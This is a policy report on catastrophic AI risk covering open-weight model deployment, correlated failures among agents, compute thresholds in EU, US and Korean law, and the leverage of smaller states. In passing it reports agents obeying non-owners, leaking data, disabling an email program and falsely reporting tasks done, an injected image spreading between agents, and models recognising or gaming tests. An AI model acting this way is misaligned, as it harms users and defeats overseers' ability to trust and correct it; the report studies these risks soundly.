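A repaired open-weight model helps only the deployers who install it, and a firm that has fine-tuned the old version may have to repeat that work on the new one. In their guidance, Microsoft and NVIDIA expect new weights to lag behind new threats, so they advise firms to keep filters and access limits that are quick to update.

Some repairs could be much easier to install. Han and Takahashi built a small add-on file that strengthens refusals without further training and works on different models with the same base. It raised the Llama models' safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, more than they had lost. In the Qwen family, safety gains came with a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests or a larger loss of general ability. Deployers who want to avoid accidents have every reason to use the file, even though a malicious user could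 leave it out.

First, though, someone has to discover the problem. Suppose a flaw makes an agent delete important files once in 10,000 runs, and 100 firms each run the agent 1,000 times. On average there will be ten deletions, mostly at different firms. A firm that sees only one deletion may blame its own settings. A company that hosted the agent for all 100 firms would have all ten cases in its records, though it would still have to look for them. Tse and colleagues suggest shared early-warning systems as a partial substitute. These would work only if firms were willing to report their mistakes.

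### Agents with different owners

Two agents that each work well alone can still fail together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which tell cars to move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. When the two had to clear a path together in simulations, they failed in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers designed the conflict, and they used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Newer agents might talk to each other and agree on a side, but only if they notice the disagreement in time.

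Errors can also grow as they pass from one system to the next. In another experiment from the same report, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first it could answer about 96% of factual questions correctly from the text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking a single rewrite could easily miss.

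In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six AI agents in conditions closer to everyday use. They set up the agents with OpenClaw, free software that lets people run a personal assistant with its own memory, email and access to a computer. Four agents used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and also tried to trick them.

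The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed private information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent that was trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported a task as finished when it wasn't.

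Other attempts failed, including one to get an agent to help fake an email. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the eleven cases show what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does. The agents also rarely took the initiative and needed a lot of human help, so newer models that need less help may pose a greater risk.

Many people run such agents with poor security. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites findings that 63% of OpenClaw installations connected to the internet had no authentication, the step that checks who is giving the commands. Of 31,000 add-ons for agents, 26% had flaws that an attacker could exploit. These figures measure exposure, and there is much less public evidence of actual accidents with self-hosted agents. The case of Tencent's agents, which may have run up charges on another company's account, is similar, but a large company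 was running them.

Older software has already caused harm through interactions between programs with different owners. German petrol stations began widely using automatic pricing programs in 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high together. Drivers paid more even if no station owner had asked for that. The programs were far simpler than today's agents, so this kind of failure doesn't depend on frontier capability.

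### What many deployers do better

Having many deployers can also make a system safer. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model for flaws that its developer missed, and publish what they find. Deployers who choose different models are less likely to fail together, as the hospital example shows. Fine-tuning may also add some variety, since Han and Takahashi's Llama models differed widely in safety despite their common base. However, people tend to choose whichever model is best or cheapest, and nobody is responsible for keeping their choices diverse.

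Most deployments are probably also too small to do much damage. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so many of the downloads were of fairly weak models. An agent that sorts invoices can lose a firm money, but it can't shut down a power station unless someone connects it to one.

Closed models create shared points of failure as well. When OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, customers couldn't keep running their own copy of the old version, as users of an open-weight model can. If 100 firms depend on one closed service, a bad update or an outage can affect all of them at once.

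Failures of centrally hosted and open-weight models often differ in how long they last. Suppose a bad update to a hosted model disrupts 100 firms for three days before the provider reverses it, a total of 300 days of disruption. If a flaw in an open-weight model disrupts 100 firms, and 80 install a fix after three days and 20 after a year, the total is 7,540 days, 7,300 of them at the 20 slow firms. But if the damage happens in the first hour, a quick reversal helps little, and the firms are better off using different models from one another.

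### From many accidents to a catastrophe

Small accidents don't become a catastrophe just by adding up. Ten thousand errors that cost $10,000 each come to $100 million, which society can absorb when the errors are spread across places and times. A catastrophe would need many failures at once in essential systems, or failures that cause further failures.

Suppose each failure causes *k* others on average. If *k* is below 1, the expected total from a single first failure is:

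1 ÷ (1 − k)

At *k* = 0.5 the total is 2, and at *k* = 0.9 it is 10. If *k* is above 1, failures can keep multiplying until no systems are left to reach or somebody stops them.

Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which a single manipulated image contained instructions that made an agent misbehave and pass the image on. In networks of up to a million agents, the number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, so at one step per waking, 20 steps would take ten hours.

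A shared flaw makes such a spread much easier, because the same instructions work on every agent that has it. If each affected agent contacts two others and all of them run the vulnerable model, *k* is 2. If only one in five runs it, *k* falls to 0.4, and an outbreak reaches fewer than two agents on average. A mix of models can therefore protect even the people who chose the vulnerable one, much as vaccination protects the unvaccinated.

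The damage then depends on what the agents control and whether people can manage without them. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to move into energy management and transport. No accident described here came close to a catastrophe, and the fastest spread happened only in a simulation. But a hospital that has stopped training staff to work without its agent would be in much more trouble after a shared failure than one that can go back to paper for a week.

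## Compute thresholds in law

The harm from a shared flaw depends on how many organisations use a model and what they connect it to. Most laws aimed at catastrophic risk are instead based on the amount of computation used to train the model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law attaches duties to a model or its developer. Legislators favour this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities.

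### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations, and working out how to adjust it takes about 4 more.

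Many recent models send each token through only a small part of the network, so only the active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using the total number of parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula with total parameters, but only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

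A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. At 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Developers have published enough about some open-weight models to apply the first formula. These estimates leave out most post-training:

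| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | At least 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 |

The Austrian regulator RTR reached the same figure for Llama, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Llama is the oldest and weakest model in the table, yet it took about four times as much compute as V4-Pro.

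Kimi K3 is harder to place, but training it probably took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. This estimate assumes that it uses the same share of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3, or about 154 billion, and that it was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Training would then have taken 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With the same active share, reaching 10^26 would take about 108 trillion tokens.

### Five laws compared

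| Law | Threshold in FLOP | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Revenue condition | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect against hacking | None | No exemption above the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report on each model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Above $500 million a year, also publish and follow a risk framework | No exemption |
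| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but report incidents within 72 hours | Above $500 million a year, also publish and follow a risk framework and register with the state | No exemption |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, set by decree | In force since January 2026 | Identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor and respond to accidents | None for these duties | No separate rule |
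| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | None | No exemption, but a separate government study |

*Article 51* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission doesn't accept planned safeguards as an argument, because it regards them as a way to manage the risk rather than evidence that there is none. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

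In California, a company whose model crosses the threshold has some duties whatever its revenue. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers published weights as well as a paid service. The law excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion does not extend to information available from a competitor's model, whereas under DeepSeek's policy a competitor's stronger open-weight model makes a release easier to approve.

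The revoked American executive order set a separate compute threshold for biology models, a thousand times lower than its general one. Compute thresholds can therefore cover small models when legislators know which kind they are worried about.

No government independently checks these numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that American and European rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. V4-Pro's estimated compute is only 6% below the EU threshold, so a developer could honestly report a figure above or below the threshold for such a model.

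### Modified models and the open-source exemption

In the EU, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification changes the model significantly. The Commission treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

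Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of its training compute. Retraining V4-Pro on 300 million tokens, the most that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models, would take about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/35,000 of that amount. A person who did this and posted the result would not become a provider under the Commission's test, though other laws might apply.

The rule makes more sense for ordinary businesses, which would otherwise need a compliance department to adapt a model to their customers' questions. The Commission adds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the limit would change the risk. That implies the original developer should consider smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, in its risk assessment.

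The open-source exemption removes only some of a developer's duties. The developer does not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model or, if the developer is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models that count as having systemic risk.

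To qualify, a model also needs, besides published weights, a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for free. The licence may contain proportionate safety restrictions. A model doesn't qualify if its licence requires very large services to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A model that its developer hosts only on a paid platform doesn't qualify either.

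The exemption matters most for a capable model just below the threshold. If GLM-5.3 was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and its licence qualifies, Z.ai does not need a representative in the EU, even though the model can build complete exploits. That would change only if the Commission designated the model.

### How a threshold favours the frontier view

A high compute threshold covers only the models trained with the most compute, so it protects the public only if danger rises with training compute. California's legislature explained this choice in the findings of SB 53, which state that the law should track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. The findings also acknowledge that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

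The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten times lower, but the definition behind it reflects the frontier view even more strongly. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission states that this is not a fixed level. Moonshot could therefore argue that Kimi K3, even if it is above the threshold, trails the leaders too far to pose a systemic risk. The Commission need not accept this, and it would also consider how far the model exceeded the threshold. Still, a near-frontier developer can make this argument because its model trails the leaders, regardless of how much the model could help an attacker.

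A fixed number also loses its meaning as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the number of months until a result that took 10^26 FLOP takes only 10^25 is:

12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(g)

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in about 25 months. This takes about 15 months if efficiency improves sixfold each year, and 12 months if it improves tenfold, which is the newer estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A model that had to meet California's safety requirements in 2026 could therefore have an equally capable successor in 2028 whose training compute is well below the threshold.

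The leaders' training runs are growing at the same time, so the threshold also catches more models that are no longer exceptional. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, or a fourfold increase each year. Suppose a legislator sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and returns to it two years later:

| Aim | Change needed over two years | New threshold |
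|---|---|---|
| Keep singling out the leading models | Raise it 16-fold | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Keep catching the original level of capability, at threefold efficiency gains a year | Lower it ninefold | 1.1 × 10^24 |

The two revised thresholds differ by a factor of 144. The threshold should rise if catastrophic risk lies with the most capable models, and fall if it spreads with open-weight models close behind them. A legislator who promises only to keep the threshold up to date has therefore left out the most important part, which is whether to raise or lower it.

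Current law leans towards raising compute thresholds over time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that updates should ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the state's legal definition so that it applies to models at the frontier. If either government raises its threshold for this reason, it will release near-frontier models from duties just as they become more capable.

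### Distillation, reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

Even an up-to-date threshold accounts for only part of what makes a model capable. Distillation lets a small training run benefit from a much larger one. Under the Commission's rules, a developer counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it.

Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model with 500 billion active parameters, then uses that model to generate a trillion tokens for training a smaller one. Generating the tokens takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 10^24 FLOP. If training the smaller model takes another 4 × 10^24, its official total is 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold. The large model would be subject to the law if the company offered it in the EU, but the company could publish the smaller one without the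 systemic-risk duties.

As first signed, New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from larger ones at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) replaced that version, and its definitions no longer mention distillation. If the disputed accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable is true, the original wording might have covered Moonshot's Kimi K3.

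Reinforcement learning makes a model's training compute harder to estimate. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts many tasks and is trained to favour whatever worked. SB 53 and the RAISE Act expressly count the compute this uses, and the Commission's general rule counts all compute that improves the model's capabilities. But the simple formula leaves out the compute used to generate the attempts, and outsiders rarely know how many there were. If V4-Pro generated 6 trillion tokens of attempts, that would use about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to bring its estimated total to the EU threshold.

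Reinforcement learning can also give a model a dangerous skill without adding much to its total training compute. A legal threshold based only on that total can't separate a post-training run that taught a model to build exploits, as Z.ai's did, from one that improved a harmless skill such as writing poetry.

The thresholds don't count compute used to run a model, even though extra tokens let GPT-5.3-Codex handle much longer hacking tasks in Lyptus Research's tests. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, 10 million tokens take about 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities without crossing a training threshold: using a lot of compute to run the model, retraining a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an already trained model.

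*Beyond Training* still considers the thresholds useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but not for governing what happens after training.

### A first filter or a measure of danger

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023 that much smaller models outperformed the following year. She recommended thresholds that adjust to current models, and an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk.

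An adjusting threshold would stop the law from covering a growing number of unexceptional models, but it would also make the law worse at catching old capabilities in cheaper models, which is the main concern on the diffusion view. The index is more promising if it includes tests of particular dangerous skills.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and then base the required precautions on that examination. They favor compute because it tends to rise with capability, is inexpensive to measure and is known before a model is released. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden on the industry stays small because few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

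Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold although it is no longer dangerous by current standards. On this view, that is a minor problem, because Meta can test the model and explain why it needs no further precautions. A model that the filter misses is a bigger problem, because nobody has to examine it.

Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason to set a lower compute threshold for models whose weights a developer intends to publish. None of the five laws does this. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and V4-Pro. It would also cover many harmless models, so it would be reasonable only if the first examination were quick and cheap.

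AI Frontiers makes the opposite complaint, that exempting cheap models creates a "regulatory cliff" for the rest. Developers of open-weight models would face unclear liability as soon as they crossed the threshold, while closed developers could comply more easily because they keep control of their models. A light examination would make the change less abrupt. The full EU duties are harder for open-weight developers to meet, since they must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life but can't monitor the copies people have downloaded.

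### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that any threshold draws a sharp line through risks that mostly vary continuously. Regulators have to balance what they would like to know against what they can measure. Testing for dangerous capabilities comes closest to what they would like to know:

| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
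|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Borderline | Uncertain, and probably below without post-training | Probably |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Probably not |
| Able to build complete browser exploits | No published evidence | Yes | Not in the July tests |

The entry for GLM-5.3 assumes that its base model took about as much compute to train as GLM-5. If that is right, the EU threshold could easily miss the only one of the three models that is known to build complete exploits, while catching one that failed to build any. The thresholds in American and Korean law would probably miss all three.

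However, somebody has to run capability tests, and legislators must decide which models to test, so they still need a filter. The results also arrive after training, too late to prevent accidents during development. Some models, including DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017, appear to recognise when they are being tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the leading companies' own capability thresholds and the laws both do little to address who else may obtain a capability.

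A law could instead regulate the developer rather than individual models. This would suit automated AI research, where the danger comes from how a company uses its models internally and may not depend on any single training run. It would also stop a company from avoiding its duties by splitting work among smaller models. California and New York do this in part, by combining the compute threshold with a revenue test. New York first proposed covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, then switched to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

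A revenue test alone would cover every open-weight model from companies as large as Amazon, Alibaba or Tencent, including harmless ones. It might miss a young company with one very capable model and few paying customers. Releasing the weights makes such a miss more likely, because the developer earns nothing when people run the model on their own machines. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to danger if catastrophic risk spreads with open-weight models.

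Cost tests have a similar weakness, because a fixed sum pays for more FLOP as chips get cheaper, so the tests continue to cover the biggest spenders and miss the developers following them. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took both 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would also have covered a regulated model that someone retrained with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

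How widely a model is used is a better guide to correlated accidents than compute. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to consider this when designating a model below the compute threshold. An annex to the Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the European market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Popular open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b could well have that many users, but people who download a model usually don't register with its developer. A regulator would therefore also have to count downloads and the people who use the model through other companies' hosting services.

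A model's number of users is a poor basis for a threshold meant to address misuse. A newly published model has few users on its first day, but the developer can no longer withhold it, and an attacker needs only one copy.

### Changes made and proposed in 2026

New York changed its law the most during the year. Besides dropping the distillation rule and the spending test, it cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. The EU also amended its Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as AI in education and policing. The threshold for general-purpose models is still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July.

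Researchers have proposed much stricter thresholds for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which include numerical thresholds. Those four would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three would also require a licence or monitoring above a lower threshold, which the strictest proposal sets at 10^22 FLOP. That proposal would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which addresses the kind of improvement that Z.ai made between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

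A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited all four open-weight models estimated above, while a ban above 10^27 would have allowed them all. The stricter ban would slow the spread of capabilities as well as their first appearance. But governments would have to monitor far more developers and keep lowering the limit as training became more efficient.

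## What non-leading states can do about the frontier

Kenya or Norway could pass any of these bans, but nobody in either country is doing what the bans forbid. If the frontier view is right, the gravest danger lies inside a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese. A state without such a company can try to influence whether a developer may sell a model to its hospitals and ministries, and with what safeguards. Or it can try to influence what the developer trains and how it uses the resulting model internally before anyone can buy it.

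Influencing the product is much easier, but rules that apply only to what a company sells don't cover much of what worries people who hold the frontier view, such as automated AI research inside the company.

### Testing access

AISI tests leading American models, some before release, because the developers allow it, though no British law requires them to. The tests give officials time to warn banks and hospitals about what a model can do, but the government can't stop a release. OpenAI decided who would get GPT-6 Astra, however well the model did on AISI's hacking tests.

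The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warns that testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it.

Promises made in September 2026 could give outsiders more access to AI companies. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company while a model is in training can see what its agents are allowed to do, unlike testers who receive only the finished model. Embedding is therefore one of the few ways for outsiders to examine how a company uses its models internally. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also limit what they see or publish, as the terms of METR's study of rogue deployments allowed.

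A small state can benefit from another country's institute without having its own. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore sharing testing methods and knowledge of advanced systems between AISI and AI Norway, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Such sharing would give Norway British expertise, though not necessarily a right to enter any laboratory.

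### Power over a market

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

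A hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, while losing the European market would cost it $10 billion a year. The company would accept a great deal of testing to keep that market, but it would be much less willing to abandon a training run that it expected to put it years ahead of its competitors.

The Act is similarly limited because it doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that used its best model only for its own research could therefore largely avoid the Act's requirements. If the company later sold the model in Europe, the Commission could ask how it had managed the risks, but by then the most dangerous period might be over.

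The powers are also new, and using them takes political courage. When world leaders called for international oversight in September, Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch replied that a global agreement would take years to negotiate. He argued that the EU and the American government could already hold developers to account by consistently enforcing European law and the laws against computer intrusion (reported in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Trade is one reason governments hesitate. According to *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. A country of ten million people would have even less bargaining power, because a developer would lose little by leaving its market.

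### Machines, chemicals and memory

Training needs advanced chips, and chips depend on products that only a few countries make. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon for the most advanced chips. Three Japanese firms dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which the machines print, as ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* explains. South Korean firms dominate high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy, according to *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*.

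Restricting these supplies would affect a developer's internal use of models more directly than any rule about products, because a developer can't train or run a model without chips. States have used such goods as leverage before. In 2019, during a dispute over colonial-era reparations, Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals needed for screens and memory chips. Modern Diplomacy's *The Tech Cold War* (2026) reports that Japan then made 70% to 90% of them.

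It is unclear whether such a threat would work against the United States. The closest thing to a test came from 2022 to 2024, when Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its immersion machines, which are a generation older than EUV. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, a former policy lead at AISI, draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials about that episode.

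| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment, then asks allies to follow |
| January 2023 | The two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for the most advanced immersion machines |
| October 2023 | The US claims authority over sales of some less advanced ones too |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts matching rules, so the American ones no longer apply |
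| December 2024 | The US extends its controls to machines re-exported from third countries |

ASML kept shipping machines under licence, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The Dutch seemed to have won some time, but the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after the Americans discovered how much ASML was shipping. The Americans had held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason, and several regretted holding back.

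Dylan concludes that a supplier has real leverage over the leading power only if that power can't easily replace the supply, would lose more than the supplier from a cut-off, and can't force the supplier to give in by escalating. ASML meets the first condition but fails the third, because its EUV light source comes from San Diego, it makes the machines under an American licence, and the United States could also retaliate through finance or defence.

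Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI’s future* takes the opposite view, that the United States doesn't control the most important lever in its contest with China. The United States doesn't control ASML's finished EUV machines, but it does control parts that go into them. The interviews took place after the fact, though, and officials may not like to admit that a small ally worried them. ASML's position could also get stronger, because the company makes only about 70 EUV machines a year and demand for AI chips keeps growing.

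Even a successful cut-off would be a crude way to make AI safer. Chips already in data centres would keep running, and hospitals and AI laboratories alike would lose access to new ones. To use the threat precisely, the supplier would have to demand something specific, such as an end to unsupervised research agents, and then find out whether the company had complied, which again requires somebody inside the company.

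In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj takes up investor Judith Dada's proposal in the *Economist* to add Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise to the Dutch, Korean and Japanese supplies. Each supplier is fragile alone, but a group could withstand more pressure, unless the United States picked off its members one by one.

Dada's coalition would use its leverage to get access to American models. A state that wants developers to slow down would instead have to use that leverage to make a less popular demand.

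### After something has gone wrong

A state that has been harmed by an AI system has grounds to investigate that it didn't have before. Australia opened an inquiry after a breach of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. The Australian government attributes the breach to an OpenAI agent. An inquiry can use the victim's own records to establish what the agent did and check the company's account against them. This matters because developers can be slow to find such incidents themselves, as OpenAI was after the attack on Hugging Face.

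Such an inquiry can examine internal use, which product rules can't. If an agent breaks into a foreign computer during training or testing, the harm to the victim is the same even though the company had never put the agent on sale. But the state learns only about the incidents that reach it, and only afterwards. Australian investigators also can't easily compel witnesses or seize records in San Francisco, so they depend on the company's cooperation or its wish to keep Australian customers.

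Mandatory reporting would let investigators start earlier. Britain is considering how to legislate for reports of serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI* (2026). This approach works only for harms that a country can survive and investigate. A company might learn from an investigation to seal its test environments properly, but investigations are useless against a first failure that nobody can reverse.

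### Diplomacy without a seat

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories were leaders from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

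The call is not binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it also doesn't call for a slowdown, although several heads of AI companies had just done so. Its demand for testing before *deployment* mostly concerns products. The proposed institution could cover more than products if states had to be told when a model crossed a threshold inside a company, but the text doesn't specify whether they would be.

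The Netherlands signed, but Japan, South Korea, Britain, France, the United States and China had not signed at the launch. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, did commit his country to leading work on a global agreement when he spoke at the UN, and Britain chairs the G20 next year.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, Axios reported. Other states are not part of these talks, though they may not have missed much so far. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, this time with Vladimir Putin, they agreed on nothing of significance, according to *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), a column by Gideon Rachman in The Straits Times. But if Washington and Beijing did agree on limits, other states would have to live with limits designed for those two countries.

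*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when two great powers can't credibly check each other's AI systems, technically capable states such as South Korea and Singapore could mediate between them and certify that each keeps its commitments. Both powers would have to trust the broker more than they trust their own inspectors, which is a lot to ask when the secret at stake is each country's best model.

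### Treaties and a coalition against superintelligence

Some people want states to go much further and prevent the development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offers a draft treaty that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and would impose a worldwide moratorium on training AI with more than a set amount of compute.

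The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, has since published a far more detailed version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upward. It would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Unlike the EU's rules, the agreement would apply directly to what companies train and study internally.

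The United States and China would lead the agreement, since they are home to most frontier development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. Other states therefore matter to the plan mainly as places where chips must be accounted for. States with "specific leverage over AI development", possibly including the Netherlands, could join the council that governs the agreement. MIRI argues that not every state would have to join the agreement, as long as its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The plan's proponents say the political will for it does not yet exist.

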